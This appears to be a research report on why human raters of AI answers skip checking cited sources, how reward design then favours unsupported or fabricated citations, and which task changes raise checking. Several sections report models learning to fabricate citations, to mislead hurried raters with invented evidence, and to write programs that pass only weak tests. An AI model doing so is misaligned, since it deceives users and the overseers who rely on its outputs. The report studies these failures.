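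The closest evidence about deadlines comes from hackathons, where teams build something in a short time. According to *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a qualitative study, some participants normally asked AI tools for small pieces of work that they could review, but under time pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. They also had to build, debug and present, and checking seemed to be among the first steps they dropped. Participants who didn't know a field well also had trouble judging the AI's work, and more time wouldn't necessarily have solved that.

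The model predicts this behaviour, which appeared even though the participants would have to deal with any bugs themselves. But the study had no comparison group working without a deadline, so it doesn't show how much of the drop the deadline caused. The participants were also checking material for their own projects, so the study doesn't show whether raters would respond as strongly.

### What Google's contracted raters describe

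In 2023, Bloomberg reported on contractors who assessed Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini. Six of them said their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex as Google competed with OpenAI. Documents shown to Bloomberg set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, according to the extract that OSnews republished.

The guidelines sometimes discouraged thorough checks. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that Google told raters in some cases to rely on what they knew or a "quick web search", and that they did not "need to perform a rigorous fact check". One training example was a question about the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater who left the sources closed on such a task might have been following instructions, so the timer may not be the only cause.

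When other raters campaigned that year over a different complaint, a Google spokesperson told NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that suppliers managed all of the raters' employment terms, including pay and benefits. Appen, the supplier concerned, did not respond. The report does not give either company's position on how much time raters should get to check an answer.

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under new instructions, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the parts they didn't, so they could no longer use this option to avoid items they couldn't check. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, quotes a contractor who had thought skipping was meant to pass the item to "someone better".

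Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings help it measure performance in aggregate but don't directly affect its algorithms. It also said that the new wording needn't reduce accuracy, because raters were to judge only what they understood. This is a fair point about a rater who comments on the layout of a medical answer, but it is less reassuring if the same form also asks for an overall preference, since a rater who ignores the medical claims still has to choose the better answer.

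The 2025 testimony contains the most direct account of checking under time limits. A worker for Digitive, which supplies staff to GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she fact-checked all day, that she had five minutes per task, and that her time was closely monitored. Another Digitive worker recalled a manager warning Google raters that they would lose their jobs if they didn't work faster, because the company had not yet secured the project. A third called the estimated time "the almighty driver" and connected the pressure to recent layoffs.

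None of the three said they had approved answers without opening the sources. The third described colleagues who worked themselves to exhaustion trying to do more than the estimate allowed. This suggests that some raters meet a target by working harder or putting in untimed work rather than dropping checks. The survey also found that more than 60% escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Raters who pass on an item leave it unchecked, but they also avoid giving a careless verdict on it.

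Workers at GlobalLogic feared dismissal, and not only for poor work. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that hundreds of its workers lost their jobs in early 2025, and that some found out when their logins stopped working. The company also fired three workers during a dispute over a union campaign. One of them, Ricardo Levario, led a team of raters. He told Fortune (2025) that the company had restricted staff conversations after he circulated a survey about working conditions.

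Content moderators at GlobalLogic also had to keep their accuracy at 97% with a limit on how many questions they could ask one another. The model doesn't include this limit, which could affect checking. A rater who doubts whether a source supports a claim can often settle it by asking a colleague, and without that option the check takes longer. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said that Hitachi employed the workers and was responsible for their conditions.

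### Accounts from other platforms in 2026

More recent testimony comes mainly from workers on other projects and platforms. In a November 2026 essay, the Yale researcher Julián Posada cites reporting by the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), nearly all of them described growing demands, shrinking time per task and falling pay. One designer labelled videos for $21 an hour until the project ended, then saw the same work return under another name at $16.

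In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes doing timed AI training work, including image matching and reviews of AI output. His unnamed employer calculated performance from the time he spent on each task, and the software gave the task to someone else if he went over the time limit. He considered himself fast but still had to rush. In his earlier career in local government, he had encouraged staff to double-check everything, and he called time limits on work that needs accuracy a "crazy reverse incentive". This is one person's experience, and he doesn't mention citations.

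High pay doesn't necessarily free experts from these pressures. Infobae reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for US doctors, but its terms still let it suspend payments during an investigation and close an account without notice. A doctor with a good income elsewhere may not worry much about losing the account, but these terms make a record of slow work or a missed error riskier for someone who depends on it.

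Raters can also save time by having AI do the whole task. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. Schwartz doesn't say whether deadlines drove them to it. The case shows that companies sometimes detect and punish shortcuts, so L isn't always small. But detecting chatbot-written text is a different problem from detecting that a rater never opened a source.

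Several disputes about pay and hours have reached the courts. In the San Francisco case *McKinney v. Scale AI*, the company and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million over claims of unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. The judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement by 17 November 2026. A suit in Texas accuses Mercor of setting workers' rates, controlling their hours and deducting time before paying them. Neither case is about whether workers checked the material they rated.

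The Texas suit also alleges that Mercor watched workers' screens with a program called Insightful, and Salomons had to install surveillance software too. Such programs could record whether a rater opened a source before giving a verdict. If they did, the companies that set the deadlines would have much better evidence than outside researchers of how the deadlines affect checking.

### Would slower pay or longer timers restore checking?

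The testimony makes it plausible that checking falls under time pressure or piece rates, and the hackathon study found something similar among people building software. But no study described here measures how often the same kind of rater opens sources with and without a deadline, or with hourly pay and a piece rate. Without a starting rate, we can't say that checking collapses, and it may have been low even before raters were timed.

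Piece rates don't always stop people from checking. Liu and colleagues paid by the answer, but their raters still compared claims with sources because the task required them to copy out the evidence. Guan paid by the hour and had no piece-rate group for comparison. These studies show that raters check when the task requires it, but not how a change in pay would affect raters who are free to skip the sources.

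Under the model, changing only the timer or only the pay might raise checking less than hoped. A longer timer with a $1.00 piece rate removes the risk of an expired task, but a check still costs the rater at least $1.55. Switching to hourly pay removes that cost, but raters are still under pressure to work fast if the company ranks them by speed. Even with both changes, a rater who is never audited has no financial reason to open a source. They might use the extra time to reread the answer or work at a less tiring pace, which would be good for them but wouldn't necessarily raise the check rate.

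Removing the piece rate may not be enough to get raters to check sources, because even volunteers have limited time. Suppose a peer reviewer receives a paper with 60 references. Spending 30 seconds on each, just to confirm that it exists, would take half an hour, and comparing each one with the sentence that cites it would take much longer. The reviewer isn't paid per paper, but that time still comes out of research, teaching or sleep. If nobody audits the review, the reviewer's only reasons to check are conscience, curiosity or concern for their reputation. An expert could then miss an invented reference that one search would have exposed. This example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often reviewers check references.

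A direct test would randomly assign raters to a piece rate or an hourly wage, and to a short or a long time limit, with the same answers in all four groups. Some answers would cite sources that the researchers knew did not support the claims. Software would record which sources each rater opened, and the researchers would count how many of the bad citations each rater caught. Both measures matter because raters with more time might open more pages without reading them more carefully. The raters would also need to work for days rather than minutes, because the deadlines that workers describe apply to a job, and a rater's habits may be very different at the thousandth item than at the tenth.

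## What do skipped checks teach a model?

A rater who runs out of time still has to submit a verdict, and a company can train a model on it whether or not the rater opened a source. One careless verdict does little harm, because training averages over thousands of them. But if unsupported citations score well on average, training makes the model produce more of them.

### When an unsupported citation pays

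Suppose a model could either leave a claim without a citation or attach one that doesn't support it. Raters catch the bad citation with probability q. A missed one raises the answer's approval by b, and a caught one lowers it by d. On average, adding the citation changes approval by

(1 − q)·b − q·d = b − q·(b + d).

This is positive, so the citation pays, when

q < b / (b + d).

If the penalty for a caught bad citation is four times the gain from a missed one (b = 1, d = 4), the threshold is 0.2. Raters would have to catch more than one bad citation in five for the penalties to outweigh the gains.

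The check rates in the user studies fall on either side of this threshold. Participants checked about 10% of answers in Ding and colleagues' experiment and clicked a source for about 26% in Kim and colleagues'. Both groups were paid survey participants, not professional raters. Both figures also overstate q, because an answer counts as checked if the person looked at any of its citations, and a person can look without noticing the fault.

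Kim and colleagues' fictional AI system, Theta, gave three links per reply. If everyone who clicked opened one link at random, the chance of opening any particular link was 8.6%. When Theta was wrong, only 37% of those who clicked ended up with the right answer. If raters also noticed 37% of the faults behind the links they opened, the chance of a rater catching a fault behind any particular link (q) would be about 3%.

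| Assumption | q | The citation stops paying if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 26% of answers checked, every link opened, every fault noticed | 25.8% | 2.9 × b |
| 10% of answers checked, every link opened, every fault noticed | 9.8% | 9.2 × b |
| 26% of answers checked, one link in three opened, every fault noticed | 8.6% | 11 × b |
| The same, with 37% of faults noticed | 3.2% | 30 × b |
| The same, with one link in 12 opened | 0.8% | 125 × b |

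In a preference comparison, d is limited because the worst a rater can do is pick the other answer. Suppose two answers are evenly matched and a missed bad citation raises one answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Catching the citation can lower that answer's chance by at most 50 points, from 50% to zero, so d is at most ten times b and the threshold is at least 9%. With q at 3.2%, a bad citation raises an answer's overall chance of winning whenever it adds more than about 1.6 points when missed, even if every rater who catches it votes for the other answer.

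A supporting citation earns b whether or not anyone checks it, so on average it beats an unsupported one by q·(b + d). With q at 3.2%, b = 1 and d = 4, an unsupported citation still earns 0.84 on average, and a supporting one earns only 0.16 more. Training on verdicts like these would mostly teach a model to add citations, and only weakly teach it to make sure they support its claims.

Nobody has measured b, d and q for the contractors who train commercial models. Votes give a rough idea of whether bad citations help or hurt an answer overall. On Search Arena, answers with more irrelevant citations tended to win, while on SciArena, where researchers voted, answers with more irrelevant or contradicting citations tended to lose. The effect may therefore depend on who is rating.

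### When the reward model doesn't receive the source

Even when raters check every citation, a reward model may not learn to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. Suppose raters check 100 answers that each contain a sentence like the one about traffic in Marrowby, with one figure and one citation. They approve the 80 whose sources support the figure and reject the other 20. If nothing in the wording distinguishes the two groups, a reward model that receives only the question and the answer can do no better than predict an 80% chance of approval for all 100, so it scores the bad answers as high as the good ones.

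The raters' rejections still lower the reward model's scores, but they do so for every sentence of that kind, supported or not. If the model being trained then writes more unsupported sentences in the same style, their score stays the same until the company collects new verdicts and retrains the reward model. In the meantime, the reward model can only use features that tend to go with support, such as the kind of website cited or the length of the reference list.

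In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), who are not the SciArena team, write that whether the evidence backs an answer is "not an intrinsic property of the answer text". The same words can be well supported by one set of documents and unsupported by another. A reward that checks only whether the final answer is correct doesn't measure this support either. Zhao and colleagues audited 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. In 85 of them, the citations seemed to confirm one another but didn't come from independent sources.

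The text can give some evidence that a source is invented. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Tülu-3-8B, an open model, while it processed its own citations. On new questions, the classifier ranked a fabricated citation as more suspicious than a real one about 89% of the time. A reward model built on a similar network might pick up the same signal. But the signal concerns whether a work exists, so it wouldn't reveal an error like the one about Marrowby, where the report is real.

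The obvious remedy is to include the source text in the reward model's input. GopherCite did part of this by putting a quotation in the answer. Zhao and colleagues trained a small reward model that received the question, all the retrieved documents and the answer. They used it to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write answers from a fixed set of documents. A separate judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored answers to 512 questions from 1 (a main claim has no valid citation) to 7 (the answer passes every test of evidence).

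The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The share of answers with the lowest score fell from 36% to 4%, while the share with full marks doubled but reached only 10%. So the model improved most at citing something relevant at all. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with a text-only reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from supplying the documents.

A grader can also receive the evidence but give weight to something else, such as a source's reliability label. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) reports that swapping the "high" and "low" reliability labels on sources, while keeping the text the same, changed 4–23% of Qwen3 models' confident verdicts on claims. For Veri-R1, a model trained specifically to check facts, the range was 16–50%.

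The reward formula can also keep rewarding appearances. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a language model compares each claim with the cited extracts and scores it 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. But part of the reward depends only on whether the citations point to documents that exist in the system's store. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 60% of its citation reward for content and 40% for format, so a perfectly formatted answer that scored zero for content would still get 40% of the maximum.

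### Working links and missing facts

If training mainly rewards what raters notice, models should do best on the features that are easiest to check. A rater can spot a broken link with one click and an irrelevant page at a glance, but has to find and read the right passage to catch a wrong figure.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) reports this pattern. The researchers tested 14 language models as deep research agents, which run many web searches and then write a report with citations. Software matched each sentence with its citation, fetched the page and tested whether the link worked. Language-model judges decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judgements on facts by hand to calibrate the judge.

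For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of claims passed the check for what the paper calls factual accuracy. A true claim also fails this check if the cited page doesn't contain it.

| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
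| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives an example of an error that a quick look would miss. A report said that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the regulator's page on the case. The link worked and the page was about the right investigation, but its timetable gave the closing date as 3 November.

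Newer versions don't consistently change as the rater explanation predicts. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, links and relevance improved slightly while support for facts fell by 11 points, as one would expect if training rewarded only the visible features. But all three scores fell from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and rose from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6.

The low support figures also partly reflect the method. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation wasn't meant to cover. It also compares a sentence with each of its sources separately, so a sentence that needs two sources can be judged unsupported by each.

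Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search supported their claims. It also cites a test on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Relevance and support also differed in the data used for *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), where 79.3% of citations passed for relevance and 18.4% for factual support.

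### Causes other than raters

A search tool alone could explain why the links work and the pages are relevant. It returns real pages on the topic, so a model that copies the addresses correctly will do well on both measures, whether or not its raters checked the sources. Matching each fact to the right page is harder, and models could be worse at it even if raters had checked everything.

Onweller and colleagues also found that support fell as models searched more. They let GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 make between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as searches. Support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while more than 92% of links still worked and more than 92% of pages were still relevant. The paper gives the average fall as about 42%, but this is in percentage points, the average of 62 and 22.

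Rater behaviour alone can't explain this fall, because each model had the same training at every search limit. Onweller and colleagues suggest information overload, in which a model combining more pages mixes up which fact came from which page. Their measure of support could also contribute, since a model that has read more pages may write more sentences that draw on several of them. The size of the fall is uncertain because the tables give percentages without the number of citations, and GPT-5.4's starting figure of 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations.

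Training on ratings from people who didn't check the sources could still affect what a model does when it has too much material. If it couldn't match a claim to a page, a model rewarded for unsupported citations might attach the most plausible link, while one penalized for them might leave the claim out. The experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

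Citations can also go wrong when a model combines notes written by other models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems in which several AI agents each write a research note with its own numbered references, and another model turns the notes into a report. Reference 3 may be a different page in each note. If the final model confuses them, a correct claim ends up with the wrong source. Better verdicts on finished reports might not show developers where the mistake began.

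Naboulsi's main experiment compared 12 versions of the same models at different stages of training. The versions answered 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research without searching the web. Some were tested before post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. On questions about real but little-known works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% at the end. The starting figure is low partly because the raw models seldom cited anything.

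Most of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times the raw model's at that point and about 17 times after training on preferences. Training on preferences may therefore have added to the problem. The example answers might have taught the models that good answers have references without teaching them how to find real ones.

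Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it to only about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. Training that rewards guessing could produce this result, but so could following the instruction to cite, since a model that does so without being able to look anything up will invent sources. Fabrication also didn't rise most steeply on questions about little-known works, where the incentive to invent was greatest, although Naboulsi had predicted that it would.

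Naboulsi then tested which answers an evaluator would choose if it relied only on superficial features of citations, such as their number and format. It chose the post-trained answer over the raw model's 86% of the time. This gap almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so it was mostly due to citation count. A reward based on citation counts would therefore favour the models that fabricate more, but the test doesn't show that any company used such a reward or that human raters would have made the same choices.

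### Training for approval instead of correctness

Researchers have to change a reward and train again to find out what it causes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing the effect of hurried approval. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to score higher with a reward model, on a small model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers.

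Before and after this training, 35 raters from Upwork judged the answers. They had the passage on the screen but only three minutes to decide, and on average they used all of that time. An average passage was about 5,000 tokens long, which would take an ordinary reader around 15 minutes to read. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. They also ran a programming experiment in which ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

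| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific verdicts | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On the passages, the trained model wrote more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater gave those statistics as a reason to agree.

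In a pilot study, raters tested each program an average of 2.4 times, using simple inputs. The researchers imitated this incomplete check by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, wrong programs could still pass every test that a rater wrote. Rewarding a model for working links and relevant pages could have a similar effect on citations.

The three-minute limit applied only to the raters who evaluated the results. The people whose task-specific verdicts trained the model had no time limit. So the experiment shows that hurried raters approved more wrong answers after training, but it doesn't show that training on hurried verdicts caused the increase.

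In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They say in their blog post that they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But their result makes the figures in the table weak evidence of how large the effect is.

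Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. For the passages, three to five people working without a time limit supplied the correct answers, so this is the closest available comparison between checked and less reliable verdicts. The models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. But this training also changed the source of the reward, using the correct answers instead of a reward model's predictions, so the improvement may not be due to better verdicts alone. The bugs may have affected this comparison too.

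A more recent experiment suggests that accurate verdicts can improve a model's use of evidence even when nobody marks the evidence. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), researchers trained a model on records that included a verdict but didn't identify which evidence justified it. The model supplied better evidence after training, both when it trained on the verdicts alone and when the researchers also filtered its training examples against the sources. The experiment used one training run per method on one set of records, and it didn't compare careful verdicts with careless ones.

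None of these experiments compared a model trained on verdicts from raters who had opened the sources with one trained on verdicts from raters who hadn't. If reward models that don't receive the source text have the weakness described above, the difference between two such models might be small. Giving the reward model the source text should increase the effect of the raters' checking.

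## Which changes to the task make raters check more?

Requiring raters to paste a passage from the source is the change with the strongest evidence. Paid workers who had to do this judged web pages much more accurately, and experienced workers took hardly any longer. But they were judging whether a page was relevant to a search, not whether a citation supported an AI answer. None of the researchers below randomly assigned a task change to raters of cited AI answers and counted how many sources the raters opened.

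The table ranks seven remedies by how well researchers have shown that they increase checking or improve verdicts.

| Remedy | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Require a passage from the source | Paid crowd workers judging web pages | Accuracy rose from 65% to 80% |
| Have a second rater review the first | Paid crowd workers judging web pages | One reviewer raised accuracy from 80% to 85% |
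| Change how sources appear on screen | Paid survey participants, as users | Average openings ranged from 1.2 to 4.5 per person |
| Show evidence beside each claim | 26 researchers, as users | Trust fell, but participants edited no more than before |
| Plant gold items | Crowd workers on other tasks | Rewards tied to gold items improved accuracy |
| Log clicks and reading time | Crowd workers on other tasks | Logs help to predict quality, with no test of whether they increase checking |
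| Add friction | Paid survey participants, as users | An extra click reduced requests for an AI's answer |

### Pasting a passage from the source

Raters find it harder to rush a verdict when they have to copy out evidence, as Liu and colleagues' raters did. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*. Workers rated how relevant a web page was to a search. One version of the task asked only for the rating, and another also asked workers to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. For each version, the researchers collected five judgements of each of 700 pages and compared them with existing expert judgements.

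A single worker was right 65% of the time without a passage and 80% with one. The researchers didn't use the passages in this calculation, so the gain didn't come from discarding bad ones. The accuracy of a majority vote of five workers rose from 84% to 92%.

Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with a passage and 27 without. They were 8% of the workers but made about half the judgements. Newcomers took longer at first. An earlier study of film reviews found that marking the evidence doubled the time, but its raters had to mark several phrases in each review.

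Both versions paid five cents per judgement, so some workers may have avoided or abandoned the one that looked slower. If the more diligent workers stayed, that would account for part of the 15-point gain. Experience doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy rose among both new and experienced workers in the data the researchers could still analyse.

The effect on citations could be larger or smaller. It might be larger because a worker can often judge a page's relevance from its general topic, but has to find one particular passage to judge whether the page supports a claim. But if each passage took an extra 15 seconds to find and paste, a preference comparison with 24 cited claims would take six minutes longer. A company could ask for passages for only two claims picked at random, which would take far less time but leave the other 22 checks optional.

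The requirement also has to be one that raters can't meet from the answer alone. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people write short essays with the help of an AI system and required them to cite at least four different sources. In one group, participants opened sources 1.2 times on average, so they cited an average of at least 2.8 sources without opening them.

### How raters can fake the evidence

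Raters can search for a keyword and paste whatever they find. *Calpric* (2020), a project that used Mechanical Turk workers to label privacy policies, reports that workers who could choose their own text tended to pick easy segments that a keyword search would find. A rater could likewise search the Marrowby report for "12 per cent" and paste the sentence about the two streets with tram lines. That sentence would seem to support the claim about the whole town centre.

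Free-text explanations are harder to verify than passages, because software can confirm that a passage appears in the source. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers for a yes-or-no label, a confidence rating and a short explanation. They disabled right-clicking and the keyboard shortcut for copying, and admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 97%. Requiring an explanation helped them spot bad work but didn't prevent it. They still rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions, mainly because the explanation was meaningless or obviously pasted.

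Asking raters to paste a passage also works less well when the source doesn't support the claim. If a figure is missing from a 140-page report, the rater has nothing to paste. Kutlu and colleagues let workers type a fixed phrase when a page's text didn't support their judgement, and workers did so about 10% of the time. Raters checking whether a source supports a claim could answer "nothing found" to every difficult item because it is quicker than searching. To catch raters who give up too soon, a company would need to include some claims whose support is hard to find.

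*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) made selecting evidence part of judging support. The screen shows the source on the left, split into sentences. The rater selects up to three sentences that give the strongest evidence for or against a claim, then scores the support from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported). Selecting a sentence takes less effort than copying it, and the rater doesn't have to open the source because the software has already loaded it.

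Three of the researchers judged 160 claims this way, and GPT-4o-mini judged the rest. According to GPT-4o-mini's judgments, the cited sources it could read didn't support about 27% of the claims in the main text of Wikipedia articles. But the human raters were judging claims for their own paper, so they had little reason to be careless, and nobody tried the task without the selection step. The study therefore shows how to collect evidence but doesn't show whether collecting it makes raters check more.

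Software can also compare raters' passages and discard a verdict if its passage resembles nobody else's. With five workers per page, this raised accuracy from 92% to 96% in the experiment by Kutlu and colleagues, but it lowered accuracy in a 2018 study by some of the same researchers. Careful raters don't always choose the same sentences. When two raters judged the same claim in the study by Walden and colleagues, their selections overlapped only partly (an average F1 score of 54%). Careless raters, meanwhile, may all paste the first sentence that contains "12 per cent", and the filter would keep their mistaken verdicts because the passages match.

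### Splitting the work between raters

A passage also makes it easier for someone else to check a verdict. In another version of their task, Kutlu and colleagues showed reviewers the first worker's rating and passage and asked whether they agreed. Reviewers took about 26 seconds each. One worker and one reviewer together were right 85% of the time, about the same as five workers who had voted without passages (84%). At five cents per judgement, the pair cost 10 cents per page and the five workers cost 25.

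The researchers write that reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. The 82% figure seems to be for four reviewers voting together, because it would leave 4% of verdicts wrong, matching the 96% accuracy they report for four. A single reviewer corrected far fewer errors. Five workers who each pasted a passage also reached 96% accuracy after the software removed unusual passages, so reviewing had no clear advantage at that price.

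A company could have a few trained raters check whether the cited sources support each answer, while other raters judge how useful the answer is. The raters checking sources would have no reason to skip the check, since it would be their whole task. The usefulness raters could see the findings beside each answer, or the company could send the findings straight to the reward model.

The saving depends on how many people would otherwise have checked the same answers. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark built from texts with marked evidence, gives some idea of wages. Medical professionals took 31 minutes to mark the evidence in a document, at a cost of $13, or about $25 an hour. Mechanical Turk workers took 21 minutes on a different kind of document and were paid $1.50, or about $4.30 an hour. The researchers say they didn't intend to pay so little, but the task took longer than they had expected.

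Suppose a trained rater costs $25 an hour, a general rater costs $15, and checking the 24 claims in a comparison takes either of them 12.4 minutes.

| Votes on each comparison | Every voter checks | One trained rater checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.10 | $5.17 |
| 2 | $6.20 | $5.17 |
| 3 | $9.30 | $5.17 |

These costs cover only the checking. Splitting the work saves money once at least two voters would have checked each comparison. But if general raters currently skip the sources, the company isn't paying for any checks, so the $5.17 is an added expense. The company could reduce it by sending only a sample of comparisons to the trained raters. If a single support rater makes a mistake, every voter who relies on that rater's findings will repeat it. None of these studies compared separate support raters with raters who did both jobs.

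### Changing how sources appear on screen

He and Liu randomly assigned the participants in their 2026 experiment to one of four displays. All four gave each source's title, website and a snippet of text, but they put these details in different places:

- The collapsible list hid them behind a button above the answer.
- Hover cards showed them when the cursor rested on a citation.
- The footer listed them below the answer.
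- The sidebar placed them next to the sentences that cited them.

Participants in every group saw about 26 citations and could open a source with one click.

| Display | Reading sessions per person | Total reading time per person | Citations opened, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 4.48 | 69 seconds | 17% |
| Sidebar | 2.61 | 52 seconds | 10% |
| Footer | 2.23 | 41 seconds | 9% |
| Hover card | 1.22 | 23 seconds | 5% |

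There were almost exactly as many reading sessions as clicks on sources, so each session probably began when a participant opened a source. The last column assumes that nobody opened the same source twice. A session lasted roughly 15 to 20 seconds, which may be enough to find a sentence in a short article but not in a long report.

*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) had also found the most clicks with the collapsible list and the fewest with hover cards. In that experiment, 394 people wrote essays on the same three topics, and some saw no sources. Participants clicked a source 0.85 times on average with the collapsible list and 0.32 times with hover cards. People hovered over sources about 25 times each with the footer and sidebar, compared with four or five times with the other two displays, but they still rarely clicked, and some of the hovers may have been accidental.

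The instructions may have mattered at least as much as the display. In the 2025 experiment, participants were only told to use credible and accurate information. In the 2026 experiment, they had to cite four sources and watch a video about how to open them. Average openings were about five times as high in 2026 with the collapsible list, and almost four times as high with hover cards. However, the participants and other details also differed between the experiments, so this comparison is much weaker than the one between displays.

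### Does a preview replace a check or prevent one?

He and Liu suggest that participants with hover cards clicked less because the card already gave them the source's details. Ouyang and Narechania similarly inferred that their students, who hovered more than they clicked, preferred quick previews. Whether a preview can replace opening the source depends on what it contains. If it includes the passage behind the claim, a reader can compare the two without opening anything, much as WebGPT's contractors could. If it contains the Marrowby report's title and opening lines, the reader learns that the source is real and relevant, but not that the 12 per cent applies to two streets.

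The extra openings with the collapsible list may not all have been checks either. A participant who sees only a number has to open the source or expand the list to find out what the source is, so some of the 4.48 openings may have given participants only the information a hover card would have shown.

The essays are weak evidence in favour of previews. He and Liu used a language model to score the essays for critical thinking. As the AI system gave more citations, participants with hover cards scored better on evaluating evidence than participants with the collapsible list. But this was one of 24 similar comparisons, so it could be chance, and participants could discuss evidence well without checking any citations. Trust didn't differ significantly between the displays.

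Neither experiment included deliberately bad citations. A direct test would be to plant some, give half the participants hover cards, and count the errors each group caught. If the group with cards opened fewer sources but caught as many errors, the cards would have been an adequate substitute for opening the sources. If that group caught fewer errors, the cards would have led participants to skip checks they needed to make.

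### Showing the evidence beside the claim

People who find clicking tiresome often ask to see the relevant passage instead. Interview participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to show whether a chatbot's answer is reliable, suggested quotations from the source. The study also recommends a dropdown within the answer rather than a pop-up, which can seem disconnected from the text. Guan found that short extracts can cut a rater's comparison time from 31 seconds to 9, but that doesn't show what raters do with the time they save.

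In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing people evidence matched to an AI's claims changes what they do. They asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one a summary of four papers on Mars exploration and the other a defence of one of those papers. For one draft, participants could click a highlight in the AI's answers to see the source text. For the other, they used the PaperTrail tool, which splits an answer into claims, matches the claims with evidence from the papers and marks any that have none.

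Trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how much of the draft each participant kept:

reliance = 1 − (words changed / length of the longer version).

A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing. The average was 0.73 with ordinary source links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, so participants didn't rewrite more of the AI's text with PaperTrail, although they became more sceptical of the AI. Average clicks on the evidence rose from 8.3 to 12.5, but this difference wasn't significant, and PaperTrail had more things to click. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

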